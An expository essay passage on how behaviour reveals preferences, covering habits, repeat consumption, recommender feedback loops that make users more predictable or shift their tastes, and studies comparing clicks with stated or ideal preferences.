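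The formula assumes that asking a user a question reveals what she wants without affecting what she does. In Yang's experiment, even an offer to share the assistant's view reduced the share of people who sent a letter from 88.3% to 60.7%. Of the 61 people who received the offer, 37 accepted. Those who heard the view were more likely to want to suspend afterwards than those who declined it (67.6% against 41.7%), though those who accepted may have had more doubts to begin with. The offer may have kept some people from sending a letter by mistake. A neutral question, such as "Do you mean the October race?", might have less influence than an offer of advice.

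Li and colleagues point out that an agent can complete a task correctly and still wear the user out with repeated questions and needless confirmations. How much checking people want also varies by person and situation. Hanna may want her assistant to act without asking at work but confirm before messaging her family.

An assistant can often strike a better compromise by doing what the user asked and mentioning the conflict separately, so the user can act at once or reconsider. Yang recommends that assistants tell users about any material change separately from the text they write and get explicit approval for it. But none of the six groups in the experiment received both the letter they had asked for and a separate note of concern, so the results don't show how many people would have sent the letter or changed their minds.

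A flag also has to contain enough information to be useful. Cahyono tested this with users whose stored profiles described them as anxious and fond of brevity, and who also asked the assistant to keep things simple. A one-line instruction to keep critical points and admit any omissions cut silent omissions to between 2% and 8% of answers, but much of the omitted content was still missing. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the share of answers with a critical gap fell only from 47% to 31%. It fell to 19% when the model first listed what the user had to know, without seeing the stored profile, and then wrote a short answer that included those points. This method takes one extra call to the model and doesn't require asking the user a question.

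## Whether habitual and repeated acts show what people want

Suppose Hanna has played her sleep track every night for a month. If she plays it out of habit, she could keep playing it long after she stopped wanting to hear it. How much the thirty plays show about what she wants depends on how strong the habit is and how long it lasts.

### What thirty plays are worth

Let *k* be the probability that habit takes over on a given night, so that Hanna plays the track whether or not she wants it. When habit doesn't take over, she plays it with probability 0.9 if she wants it and 0.1 if she doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a single play is:

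[*k* + 0.9(1 − *k*)] / [*k* + 0.1(1 − *k*)]

With no habit, this ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. With *k* at 0.8, it is 0.98/0.82, or about 1.2. The table starts from an even chance that she wants the track.

| Strength of habit (*k*) | Chance that she plays it | Likelihood ratio of a play | Chance that she wants it, after a play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 1.2 | 54% |
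| 0.95 | 97.5% | 1.04 | 51% |

A stronger habit therefore has the same effect as a more moreish feed: Hanna is easier to forecast, but each act is weaker evidence.

Thirty weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. With *k* at 0.8, a system that treats each night separately multiplies the ratio by itself thirty times and gets about 210, which raises an even chance that she wants the track to 99.5%. This assumes that she might act from habit on Monday and choose freely on Tuesday, but habits usually last longer. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that a single habit determines what she plays all month. The probability of thirty plays is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.808 if she wants the track, and almost exactly 0.8 if she doesn't. The ratio is about 1.01, and the even chance rises only to 50.3%.

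A single night when Hanna doesn't play the track can be stronger evidence about whether she wants it than a night when she does. In the night-by-night model, habit always leads to a play, so if she doesn't play the track, she must have chosen not to. The probability of this is 0.1(1 − *k*) if she wants it and 0.9(1 − *k*) if she doesn't, so the evidence is 9 to 1 against her wanting it, however strong the habit is. When *k* is 0.8, one night without the track offsets the evidence from about twelve plays.

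In the whole-month model, by contrast, the same silent night would prove that no habit governed the month, so the other 29 plays would all count at 9 to 1 in her favour. Neither model allows for a flat phone battery, which can interrupt a habit without showing anything about what she wants. A service needs some idea of why a gap occurred before it draws strong conclusions from it.

Habits also cause trouble for systems that give recent acts more weight, because a habitual act can be recent even when the want behind it is old. Suppose Hanna picked the track two years ago, during a spell of bad sleep that has long since ended. With a half-life of 30 days, last night's play still has 98% of its weight, and all her nightly plays together weigh as much as about 43 plays made today. An album she sought out and played once three months ago has an eighth of a play's weight. The track therefore counts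 more than 300 times as much as the album, even though the want behind it may be much older. A shorter half-life would make this worse, because it would reduce the album's weight much faster than the track's.

### How a habit outlasts a want

Habits probably begin as actions that get people what they want. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes a classic test in rats of whether a habit can outlast the want behind it. An experimenter trained the rats to press a lever for food, then, with no lever present, made the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats carried on.

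The usual explanation is that planning and habit store different things. Planning combines the knowledge that the lever brings food with the knowledge that the food is now bad. A habit reflects only the past results of pressing, and pressing had never brought these rats a bad result. For a similar reason, someone might keep playing a podcast on the way to work even though they would no longer choose it if asked.

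In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) tested the same idea with popcorn. They gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn, either an hour or a week old, to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. Another 60 people ate the same popcorn while watching music videos in a meeting room. People should want less of the stale popcorn, and the meeting room removes the usual cue for eating it. In a second study, 89 people at the cinema ate with either their usual hand or their other hand. Using the other hand makes the practised movement harder to do automatically.

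The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale. A strong habit here means eating popcorn at the cinema unusually often.

| Popcorn habit | Study 1: cinema | Study 1: meeting room | Study 2: usual hand | Study 2: other hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −30 | −11 | −12 | 0 |
| Moderate | −20 | −17 | −1 | −6 |
| Strong | −10 | −23 | +9 | −13 |

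In the cinema, people with weak habits ate much less when the popcorn was stale, and people with strong habits cut back least. In the meeting room the order reversed, and people with strong habits cut back most. They disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else, so the amount they ate at the cinema was a poor guide to how much they liked it.

Neal and colleagues say that people with strong habits ate the same amount of fresh and stale popcorn at the cinema, but the study was too small to show this. The difference of 10 points was not statistically significant, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 23 points to a rise of 4. The pattern across the groups is better evidence. It was modestly significant in both studies (*p* = 0.043 and 0.029), but weaker when the analysis controlled for how much each person liked the popcorn (*p* = 0.07 and 0.13). People weren't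 randomly assigned to the cinema or the meeting room. The results also exclude anyone who refused the popcorn or ate none of it, and these may have been the people most sensitive to its taste.

In a pilot for the study, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good. People give sensible reasons for what they do, so asking them why may not uncover a habit. Asking them to rate the popcorn in front of them worked better. Similarly, a music service would learn more by asking Hanna whether she enjoyed last night's track than by asking why she plays it.

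Observers make a similar mistake about other people's habits. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the same route home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Of those who had seen the route twice, 94% expected the commuter to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen it eight times. In earlier research on virtual mazes, most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts that later became available. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that observers allow for habit, but not enough, and engineers looking at a log could easily make the same error.

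### Habits that people are happy with

People also repeat things because they like them, and a habit is often what remains of many good decisions.

Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, asked 105 people in the UK and Australia six times a day for a week what they were doing, and how habitual and intentional it was. Habit triggered 65% of the acts, and 76% were in line with the person's intentions. According to the University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025), 46% were both triggered by habit and in line with intentions. These figures imply that people intended about 71% of the acts that habit triggered, compared with 76% of all acts. A habitual trigger is therefore only weak evidence that the person didn't intend the act.

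The participants judged their own intentions, and some may have decided afterwards that they had intended what they were doing. Intending to do something is also a lower standard than wanting it on reflection. Even so, a system that ignored every habitual act would ignore many that people had intended.

Rebar and colleagues also separate habits that start an act from habits that help people carry it out smoothly. The second kind was involved in 88% of acts. If Hanna decides each evening that she wants music and then taps through the app out of habit, the play is still evidence that she wanted music. So only habits that start an act belong in *k*.

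Predictability can't separate habits from tastes either. Suppose Hanna's years of listening have made a service 99% sure that she likes a certain band, and she has no habit of playing it. The chance that she plays its new album is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or 89%. That is almost the same as the 90% chance that she plays her nightly track when *k* is 0.8 and the service has no idea whether she wants it. But the likelihood ratio is 9 for a play of the album and only 1.2 for a play of the track. A rule that discounted both plays for being predictable would stop recommending the band because she had listened to it so consistently.

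### Recent repeats and boredom

Models can predict what people will return to without measuring how much they like it. *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2014) compared several ways to predict which earlier item a person would choose again, using records of places people visited, businesses they clicked on in Google Maps, Wikipedia pages they opened and YouTube videos they watched. One model gave each item a fixed quality score. Another assumed that people copy one of their own past choices and are more likely to copy a recent one.

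Suppose Hanna's last four tracks, latest first, were a lullaby, a jazz piece, the same lullaby and a rock song, and the copying model weights them 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The weights add up to 2.08. The lullaby's two plays account for 1.33 of that, so the model gives it a 64% chance of being next. The jazz piece has a 24% chance and the rock song 12%.

The copying model did better than the one based on quality. Combining the two always worked best, but the copying model alone did nearly as well. Its success doesn't prove that the repeats are habits, since someone planning a trip will keep opening the same pages because they need them.

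Recent repeats would be even harder to interpret if people grew tired of things they repeated. *Novelty Learning via Collaborative Proximity Filtering* (Kumar and Schrater, 2016) describes how people typically like a song more over the first few plays, then become bored with it, and partly regain their liking after a break. A service that recommends a song because someone has played it often may therefore do so just as they are getting bored with it. However, Anderson and colleagues found no sign in their data that people became less likely to return to things as they repeated them.

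Both findings could be right, because someone can keep returning to a song after they have started to like it less. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a delay of this kind. In their model, heavy use wears down a person's interest and rest restores it, while the rate of use changes as follows:

new rate = old rate × (1 − *α* + *β* × interest)

Here *α* is the rate at which use would decline on its own, *β* is how strongly good recommendations draw the person back, and interest runs from 0 to 1. Use grows as long as *β* × interest is greater than *α*. If *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.5, use would keep growing until interest fell to 0.6, when the person had lost 40% of their interest. A system that measured only use would not detect the loss before then. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method for timing breaks on simulated users based on real data, so the delay is still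 an assumption about how real people behave.

People can also appear bored with something when they are not. They often seem to play a song less and less before they abandon it. *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* reproduces this pattern with a model that does not include boredom. If people only copied their recent choices, a song they happened not to play for a while would become less likely to come up again, and some songs would disappear by chance. Anyone who looked back at only those songs would find growing gaps between plays before the end. A service that treated those gaps as a sign of boredom could drop a song that the listener still liked.

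### Changing the cue or the default

To tell a habit from a taste, a system can look for a change that should affect only one of them. The popcorn study did this with the meeting room. For Hanna, the change might be a week at her sister's house. If the unfamiliar bedroom reduces *k* from 0.8 to 0.1, a single play there has a likelihood ratio of 0.91/0.19, or 4.8, which is far stronger evidence than thirty plays at home under one lasting habit.

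A music service can sometimes detect such changes, for example when someone travels, buys a new speaker or changes their working hours. Neal and colleagues cite studies in which people who moved to a new home without the old cues apparently became freer to act on their goals. But a new setting can also change what someone wants. Hanna may sleep badly at her sister's and want the track more than she does at home, so playing it there wouldn't show that she wants it every night.

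Another method is to remove a default. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* did this with 76 regular Netflix users in the United States (2024). Netflix normally starts the next episode after five seconds unless the viewer does something. Half of the participants, chosen at random, turned this feature off for 10 to 17 days. Allowing for what each group had watched over the previous six months, they watched 21 minutes less a day than the others. Their sessions were 17 minutes shorter, and they took about 24 seconds longer between items.

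So some of the viewing in a normal Netflix log happens only because people don't have to choose it. Similarly, the 20 people interviewed for *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus* (Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues, 2023) described features that encouraged them to watch more than they had planned. But the experiment doesn't show that the missing 21 minutes were unwanted. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good, and some may have valued the convenience. They also watched with other people almost half of the time, so what they watched partly reflected those people's wishes.

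A third option is to ask users directly, which *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) did in a field experiment that also tried changing defaults and paying for a trial. Of the 2,354 participants, 96% used Google for most of their searches. Only 1.2% of the Google users asked to choose a default search engine chose Bing, which suggests that nearly all of them were using Google because they preferred it.

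Other Google users were offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks before making the same choice. About 58% switched, and a third of those chose to keep Bing, or about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Many said Bing was better than they had expected or they had got used to it. People in the first group seem to have answered honestly, but most had little experience of the alternative. By contrast, 14% of Bing users moved to Google as soon as they were asked to choose.

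A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, with no instructions about what to do afterwards. Among the Google users who accepted, 46% were still using Bing two months later. When Allcott and colleagues asked people why they had kept using it, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered. These two kinds of user would look much the same in a search log. Asking people after they had tried both search engines gave a better answer than asking or watching them beforehand, though few companies would pay their users to try a competitor.

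### Quick choices and the algorithms trained on them

Automatic choices can mislead a system even when no habit is involved. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied one possible result, a tendency to favour people from one's own group. They expected this bias to be stronger in quick choices than in careful ones, and algorithms trained on quick choices to inherit more of it.

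In their first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a film's quality could not explain any preference for certain names. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and a much less stressful clock.

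People in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if someone from their own group recommended it. Without the rush, the difference was 1.4 points. People chose about 18% of the films recommended by members of other groups, so these are relative increases of about 18% and 8%. The smaller effect narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but that doesn't mean it was zero, so Agan and colleagues go too far in concluding that names mattered only to people in a hurry.

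A second experiment with 753 white men did not replicate the result. Participants favoured their own group by 0.5 points when rushed and 0.8 points when not rushed, and neither figure was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of about 2 points in either condition.

The team then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices from each experiment and another on the unrushed ones, and had them rank films for the same set of people. The table shows how much higher the algorithms placed films recommended by someone in the user's own group.

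| Experiment | Trained on rushed choices | Trained on unrushed choices |
|---|---|---|
| First (981 people) | 2.7 places | 1 place |
| Second (753 white men) | 3.3 places | 1.9 places |

An algorithm can turn a small bias into a large one because it ranks items by their predicted chance of a click. Suppose users click on 18.5% of films recommended by their own group and 18.0% of the rest. If two films are otherwise alike, the algorithm will put the one recommended by the user's own group first every time.

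The second experiment's results are still puzzling. Its rushed participants showed slightly less bias than the unrushed ones, yet the algorithm trained on their choices showed more. With so few people to learn from, the algorithm may have picked up a chance pattern. The first experiment is better support for the theory, because its choices and rankings show effects in the same direction.

Agan and colleagues examined two Facebook algorithms to see whether something similar happens on a real platform: News Feed, which ranks posts, and "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about interacting with a post. The gap was fairly small, at 0.22 standard deviations on a combined measure.

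In the main American study, 662 users shared their screens while researchers recorded the first 60 posts in their feeds. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post from a person, without knowing that the study was about race. Posts by people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher than other posts with the same rating. The team also checked friend suggestions for 436 users and detected no difference. Any advantage for the user's own race in those suggestions was probably less than 0.19 places.

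The team repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. Posts from the user's own religious group appeared 1.11 places higher. The difference for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place, but with such a small sample the true figure could have been as high as 0.84, so the contrast between the two algorithms is less certain in India.

Agan and colleagues call a difference of a little over one place in a list of 60 sizeable because, in the United States, posts from the user's own group that were among their least wanted quarter ranked about as high as posts from other groups in the next quarter up. This also shows how weakly the feed followed what people said they wanted. If moving up a whole quarter in the ratings raises a post by only about one place, a modest bias can cancel that gain.

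The bias was larger in users' interactions than in their ratings. For 104 of the American users, people of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed and 59.9% of the last ten the user had reacted to or commented on. A system that measured preference by these interactions would treat users as favouring their own group much more than their ratings suggest.

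The comparison between the two Facebook algorithms can't show that quick behaviour caused the difference. One ranks posts by people the user already knows, while the other suggests people the user may not know. The algorithms also use different information, which outsiders can't see. The ratings differed too, because users said how much they wanted to see a post but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend. Friends of the same race might also live closer or talk more often, which could explain why their posts ranked higher. The team did check that family members weren't responsible. The audits are good evidence that the feed differed from what people said they wanted, but the evidence that haste was the cause comes mostly from the first film experiment.

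As a remedy, Agan and colleagues suggest comparing a quick behaviour with a slower one and using the gap between them to estimate the automatic part. This estimate depends on how much automatic bias remains in the slower behaviour, which can't be determined from the log. Suppose users favour their own group by 3 points in the quick behaviour and 1 point in the slower one. If the slower behaviour has no automatic bias, the users' real preference is 1 point and the other 2 points in the quick behaviour are automatic. If the slower behaviour has a third as much automatic bias as the quick one, the automatic part is 3 points in the quick behaviour and 1 point in the slower one, and the users have no real preference for their own group.

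## How recommendations make their users more predictable

Habits and stable tastes make people predictable even without a recommender, but a recommender can also make its own predictions come true. It shows the videos it predicts a person will pick, the person picks from what is on the screen, and the system logs the pick as confirmation and then shows more videos like it.

Suppose Hanna likes cookery and travel videos equally and clicks on half of those she sees of either kind. On the first day, an app shows her five of each, and by chance she clicks on three cookery videos and two travel videos. From then on, the app gives eight of her ten daily slots to cookery because it has more clicks. She still clicks on half of what she sees, so on an average day she adds four cookery clicks and one travel click. After 30 days, her log looks like this:

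| | Cookery | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 237 | 63 |
| Videos clicked | 119 | 31 |
| Share of all her clicks | 79% | 21% |
| Clicks per video shown | 50% | 49% |

The user's interests haven't changed, but anyone who counts only her clicks will conclude that she much prefers cookery. The app has also become better at predicting what she will click. On the first day, it had a 50% chance of guessing the topic of her next click. Now it can guess "cookery" and be right 80% of the time.

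A lopsided count could also have other causes. Months of cookery videos might have made Hanna prefer cooking. Or she might like travel as much as ever but avoid clicking on it because she doesn't want a feed full of beaches. If narrowed exposure is the cause, the app should show her more travel. If her tastes have changed, cookery may be the right choice. If she is trying to train the app, it should treat her clicks as signs of what she wants in her future feed.

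### Narrower feeds with the same tastes

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) used early simulations to show that the loop can narrow behaviour even when nobody's tastes change. At each step, each of 100 simulated users picked one item based on how good it looked and how high the system ranked it. A user would pick the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it looked about six times as good.

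When the system learned from users' choices only once, similar users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have been under an ideal ranking, but the effect faded. When it retrained at every step on choices it had already influenced, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in value to users. This happened with every method except random ranking. Users whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's tended to get the least value.

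*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. The app had 28 celebrities record short clips telling viewers to go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it ranked these clips higher for a random tenth of its users until each person had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, the clips increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks afterwards.

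Luo and colleagues think the app had shown some people too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders produced responses that the system would not otherwise have collected, and the system kept recommending related videos after the campaign.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. If the reminders alone caused the increase, each additional recipient's use rose by an average of about 13% of a typical user's total. A clip of under 30 seconds is unlikely to do that unless it also changes what the app shows next. But the experiment doesn't show whether people had liked celebrity videos all along or came to like them by seeing more. Extra viewing at 3 a.m. also doesn't show that the new feed served them better.

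### The reward for changing what people want

According to Ashton and Franklin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever pattern of recommendations scores best, and changing users can raise the score as effectively as learning more about them.

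Suppose Hanna clicks on a steady 60% of the travel videos she sees. She clicks on true-crime videos only 50% of the time at first, but each one she sees raises that figure by 10 percentage points, up to 90%. Over ten videos, travel gets six clicks on average and true crime gets eight. A system trained to get only the next click will show her travel, while one trained to get the most clicks over all ten videos will show her true crime. By the end, the second system can predict her clicks with 90% accuracy, instead of the 60% it would have had with travel.

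Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that companies increasingly train recommenders for long-term engagement. They propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would change people before a company releases it:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and picked. The model estimates each user's current tastes, and it improves by checking how well those tastes explain the next pick.
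2. Let the new recommender choose items for simulated users. The model simulates each user's pick, adds it to the history and estimates their tastes again.
3. Compare the resulting tastes with a baseline that seems safe, such as the tastes users started with or those they would have developed with random recommendations.

The test used simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain tastes, which gave the recommender an incentive to push them towards those tastes. The table shows how valuable the users' choices were, judged by three different sets of tastes.

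| What the recommender was trained for | Users' tastes at the time | Tastes they started with | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next pick | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus the other two scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender did best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but its recommendations were worthless when judged by users' original tastes. The third got about 30% less engagement but stayed much closer to both baselines. Even the first changed users' tastes, though less than the second did.

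The method assumes a rule for how tastes lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't confirm such a rule. Carroll and colleagues also say they designed their test so that the recommender would gain from manipulating users, which won't be true in every setting.

A recommender can change people's tastes even if its design assumes that tastes are fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a common type that estimates how well each item matches a user. The chance that it recommends an item is proportional to e^(*a* × estimated match). When *a* is 0, every item is equally likely, and a larger *a* makes the system favour its current best guess more strongly. Meanwhile, each recommendation pulls the user's taste towards the recommended item:

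new taste = old taste + *β* × (item − old taste)

Here *β* is the strength of the pull, which weakens over time. Lankireddy and colleagues show that the system's estimate and the user's taste can settle at the same point. The system's engineers would then see accurate predictions and have little reason to suspect that it had changed the taste it was measuring.

When *a* is large, people grow to prefer whatever the system keeps recommending, and their final tastes depend on their initial ones. In one example with three items, users with different initial tastes all ended up with the same taste when *a* was 7, but different tastes when it was 8. In a version with many users, frequent users also influenced other people's tastes through the shared system.

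### How much tastes change outside simulations

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. Sceptics think the effect may be small because people mostly come to recommenders with their tastes already formed.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for this view. On a TikTok-like platform in India, Kalra gave 2 million randomly chosen users a feed of random posts and compared them with 6 million who kept their personalised feeds. The study focused on "toxic" posts attacking minorities. If the personalised feed had been sustaining users' taste for these posts, removing it should have weakened that taste.

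Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, so they shared a larger proportion of those they saw. Users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts now saw about 13 in a month instead of 10, but didn't share more. Political attitudes were the same in both groups in a survey of more than 8,000 users, which was precise enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points.

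Time on the platform fell by 35%. The users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand reduced their viewing the most and reported spending more time on other apps. Kalra concludes that users' behaviour is "largely immalleable", and points out that changing people's feeds in earlier experiments with Meta also did not reduce political polarisation.

A month is a short time, though, and earlier feeds may have helped form the tastes that people brought to the experiment. Those tastes could persist after the feed changed. Attitudes to minorities may also be harder to change than interests such as true crime. Kalra's theoretical model assumes that preferences are fixed, so its ability to explain the results isn't independent evidence that they are. The experiment itself is still strong evidence against large, rapid changes in this kind of taste.

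There is some evidence that recommenders influence preferences. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a 2013 study of how the ratings shown with recommended goods affect people's preferences when they use those goods, though this effect may not last. They also cite a 2014 study in which film recommendations narrowed over time, yet the people who followed them had a positive experience. The evidence that recommenders cause lasting changes in what real people want is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they influence what people see and do.

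### Users who train their feeds

People who know that a system learns from them may act with their future recommendations in mind. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no information. The player actually chose all the songs at random.

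Participants who believed likes and dislikes mattered most used them 11.7 times on average in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 times for those who believed listening time mattered most. Some may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. But the instructions about listening time didn't mention either button, and participants who received them still used the buttons about three fewer times than those given no information.

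The researchers also told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. These people used 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others, skipped more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to get better recommendations later.

When Cen and colleagues asked about real platforms, about 47% of participants described doing something similar. That figure is rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers and its results varied a lot from run to run. One participant wrote, "I try to be purposefully unpredictable." Another had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band. Others avoided "liking" songs they enjoyed, used private browsing or kept several accounts. One left a playlist running for a day or two to get more of a genre, which would fill the log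 with plays that are weak evidence of whether they liked those particular songs.

Such behaviour can mislead a company comparing two recommenders. If likes increase under the new one, users may be enjoying it more, or they may be working harder to correct it. The experiment doesn't show how common the behaviour is, since most platforms don't tell users exactly what they track, and it didn't test whether these tactics improve anyone's recommendations.

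### What random recommendations can fix

Narrowed exposure is the easiest of these problems to correct. In Hanna's log, dividing clicks by the number of videos shown almost removes the false preference for cookery. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting data to account for exposure could make users' choices less alike and more valuable to them.

If the app had stopped showing travel, it would first have to show her some travel videos at random. Netflix has varied its recommendations in a similar way, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025). For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as films or television series, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside it. This kind of variation lets a company measure how much people's viewing depends on what it shows them.

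These methods don't show whether the feed has changed what a user wants, or whether the user is glad of the change. Suppose months of cookery videos have raised Hanna's click rate for cookery to 70% and lowered it for travel to 30%. Correcting for exposure and recommending at random will both give those figures, which correctly describe what she wants now.

Random recommendations can also change people's tastes. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, a random feed eventually pulls everyone's taste to the average of all the items, wherever they began. In a simplified version with two topics, taste runs from 0 (only travel) to 1 (only cookery). If Hanna starts at 0.9 and each video moves her 10% of the way towards its topic, an evenly mixed random feed will bring her to about 0.64 after ten videos and 0.55 after twenty. So the tastes people develop under random recommendations, which Carroll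 and colleagues call "natural", may also be a product of the feed.

To look for a real change, a company could give two randomly chosen groups different feeds for several months and then show both the same mixture. If the groups still clicked on each topic at different rates, the feeds had probably changed users' tastes or habits. Strategic users would complicate even this test. If Hanna deliberately skips travel videos she would enjoy, her click rate will understate how much she likes them, however many she sees.

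### What people want to want

Even if a company knew that its feed had made Hanna keener on cooking, it would still have to decide whether that was a problem, since she might be delighted. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they are in so much good food. Other people wish they didn't enjoy their guilty pleasures. Ashton and Franklin call these wishes meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences.

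They argue that we can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences, and they criticise Carroll and colleagues for using random recommendations as the standard instead. A recommender that never departed from that standard might never help the mushroom-hater. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed.

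People may also care how their preferences change. Hanna might be proud of a taste for opera she acquired by taking a course, but resent the same taste if she learned that an app had steered her towards it to keep her watching. Franklin and colleagues call such attitudes preference-change preferences. They also warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. Someone who faintly wishes they liked documentaries more may still be right to watch comedies.

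Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask permission before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it has inferred about them, such as a fondness for 1970s musicals, and let them reject the inference. They admit that a system could get around these safeguards by changing people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), although these are usually more stable. Asking permission would also require the system to predict how a recommendation will change someone, and Carroll and colleagues have tested such predictions only on simulated users.

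## Experiments that compare what people do with what they value

Simulated users can't show whether a feed leaves real people better off. Some researchers have therefore recorded what people did alongside separate evidence of what they valued, such as their answers to questions or the money they were willing to give up.

### Twitter's ranking and the tweets people wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the team also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read both sets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

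Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But participants rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a ranked tweet would be rated higher than a chronological one in about 52 of 100 comparisons, or about 45 of 100 for political tweets. The ranked political tweets also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations) and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

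The team then built a third feed from each person's answers, keeping the ten tweets that person most wanted out of the 20 or so. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it left out tweets by the reader's opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race on Facebook, where people's ratings favoured their own group less than the feed did. People may deliberately favour their own political side, in which case a feed that follows their considered preferences could still be one-sided. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

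The evidence on time spent comes from Twitter's experiments and the evidence on value comes from the survey, so the two describe different people. Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the tweets available for the third feed, which may have left few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

A much smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted with what they engaged with in a mock feed. Of the 38 who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap between the two. They often engaged with posts from unreliable sources despite wanting good information. The researchers interviewed only people with a gap, 20 in all, so the interviews can't show how they differ from people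 whose behaviour matches their wishes.

### What people want and what they would ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train two models. Then 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles, and a program recommended one of the other ten. It chose the article it predicted the person would "actually" most want to read, the one it predicted they would "ideally" most want to read, or one at random.

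The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed. For instance, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

| Measure | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
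| Felt better off after reading it (7-point scale) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (7-point scale) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
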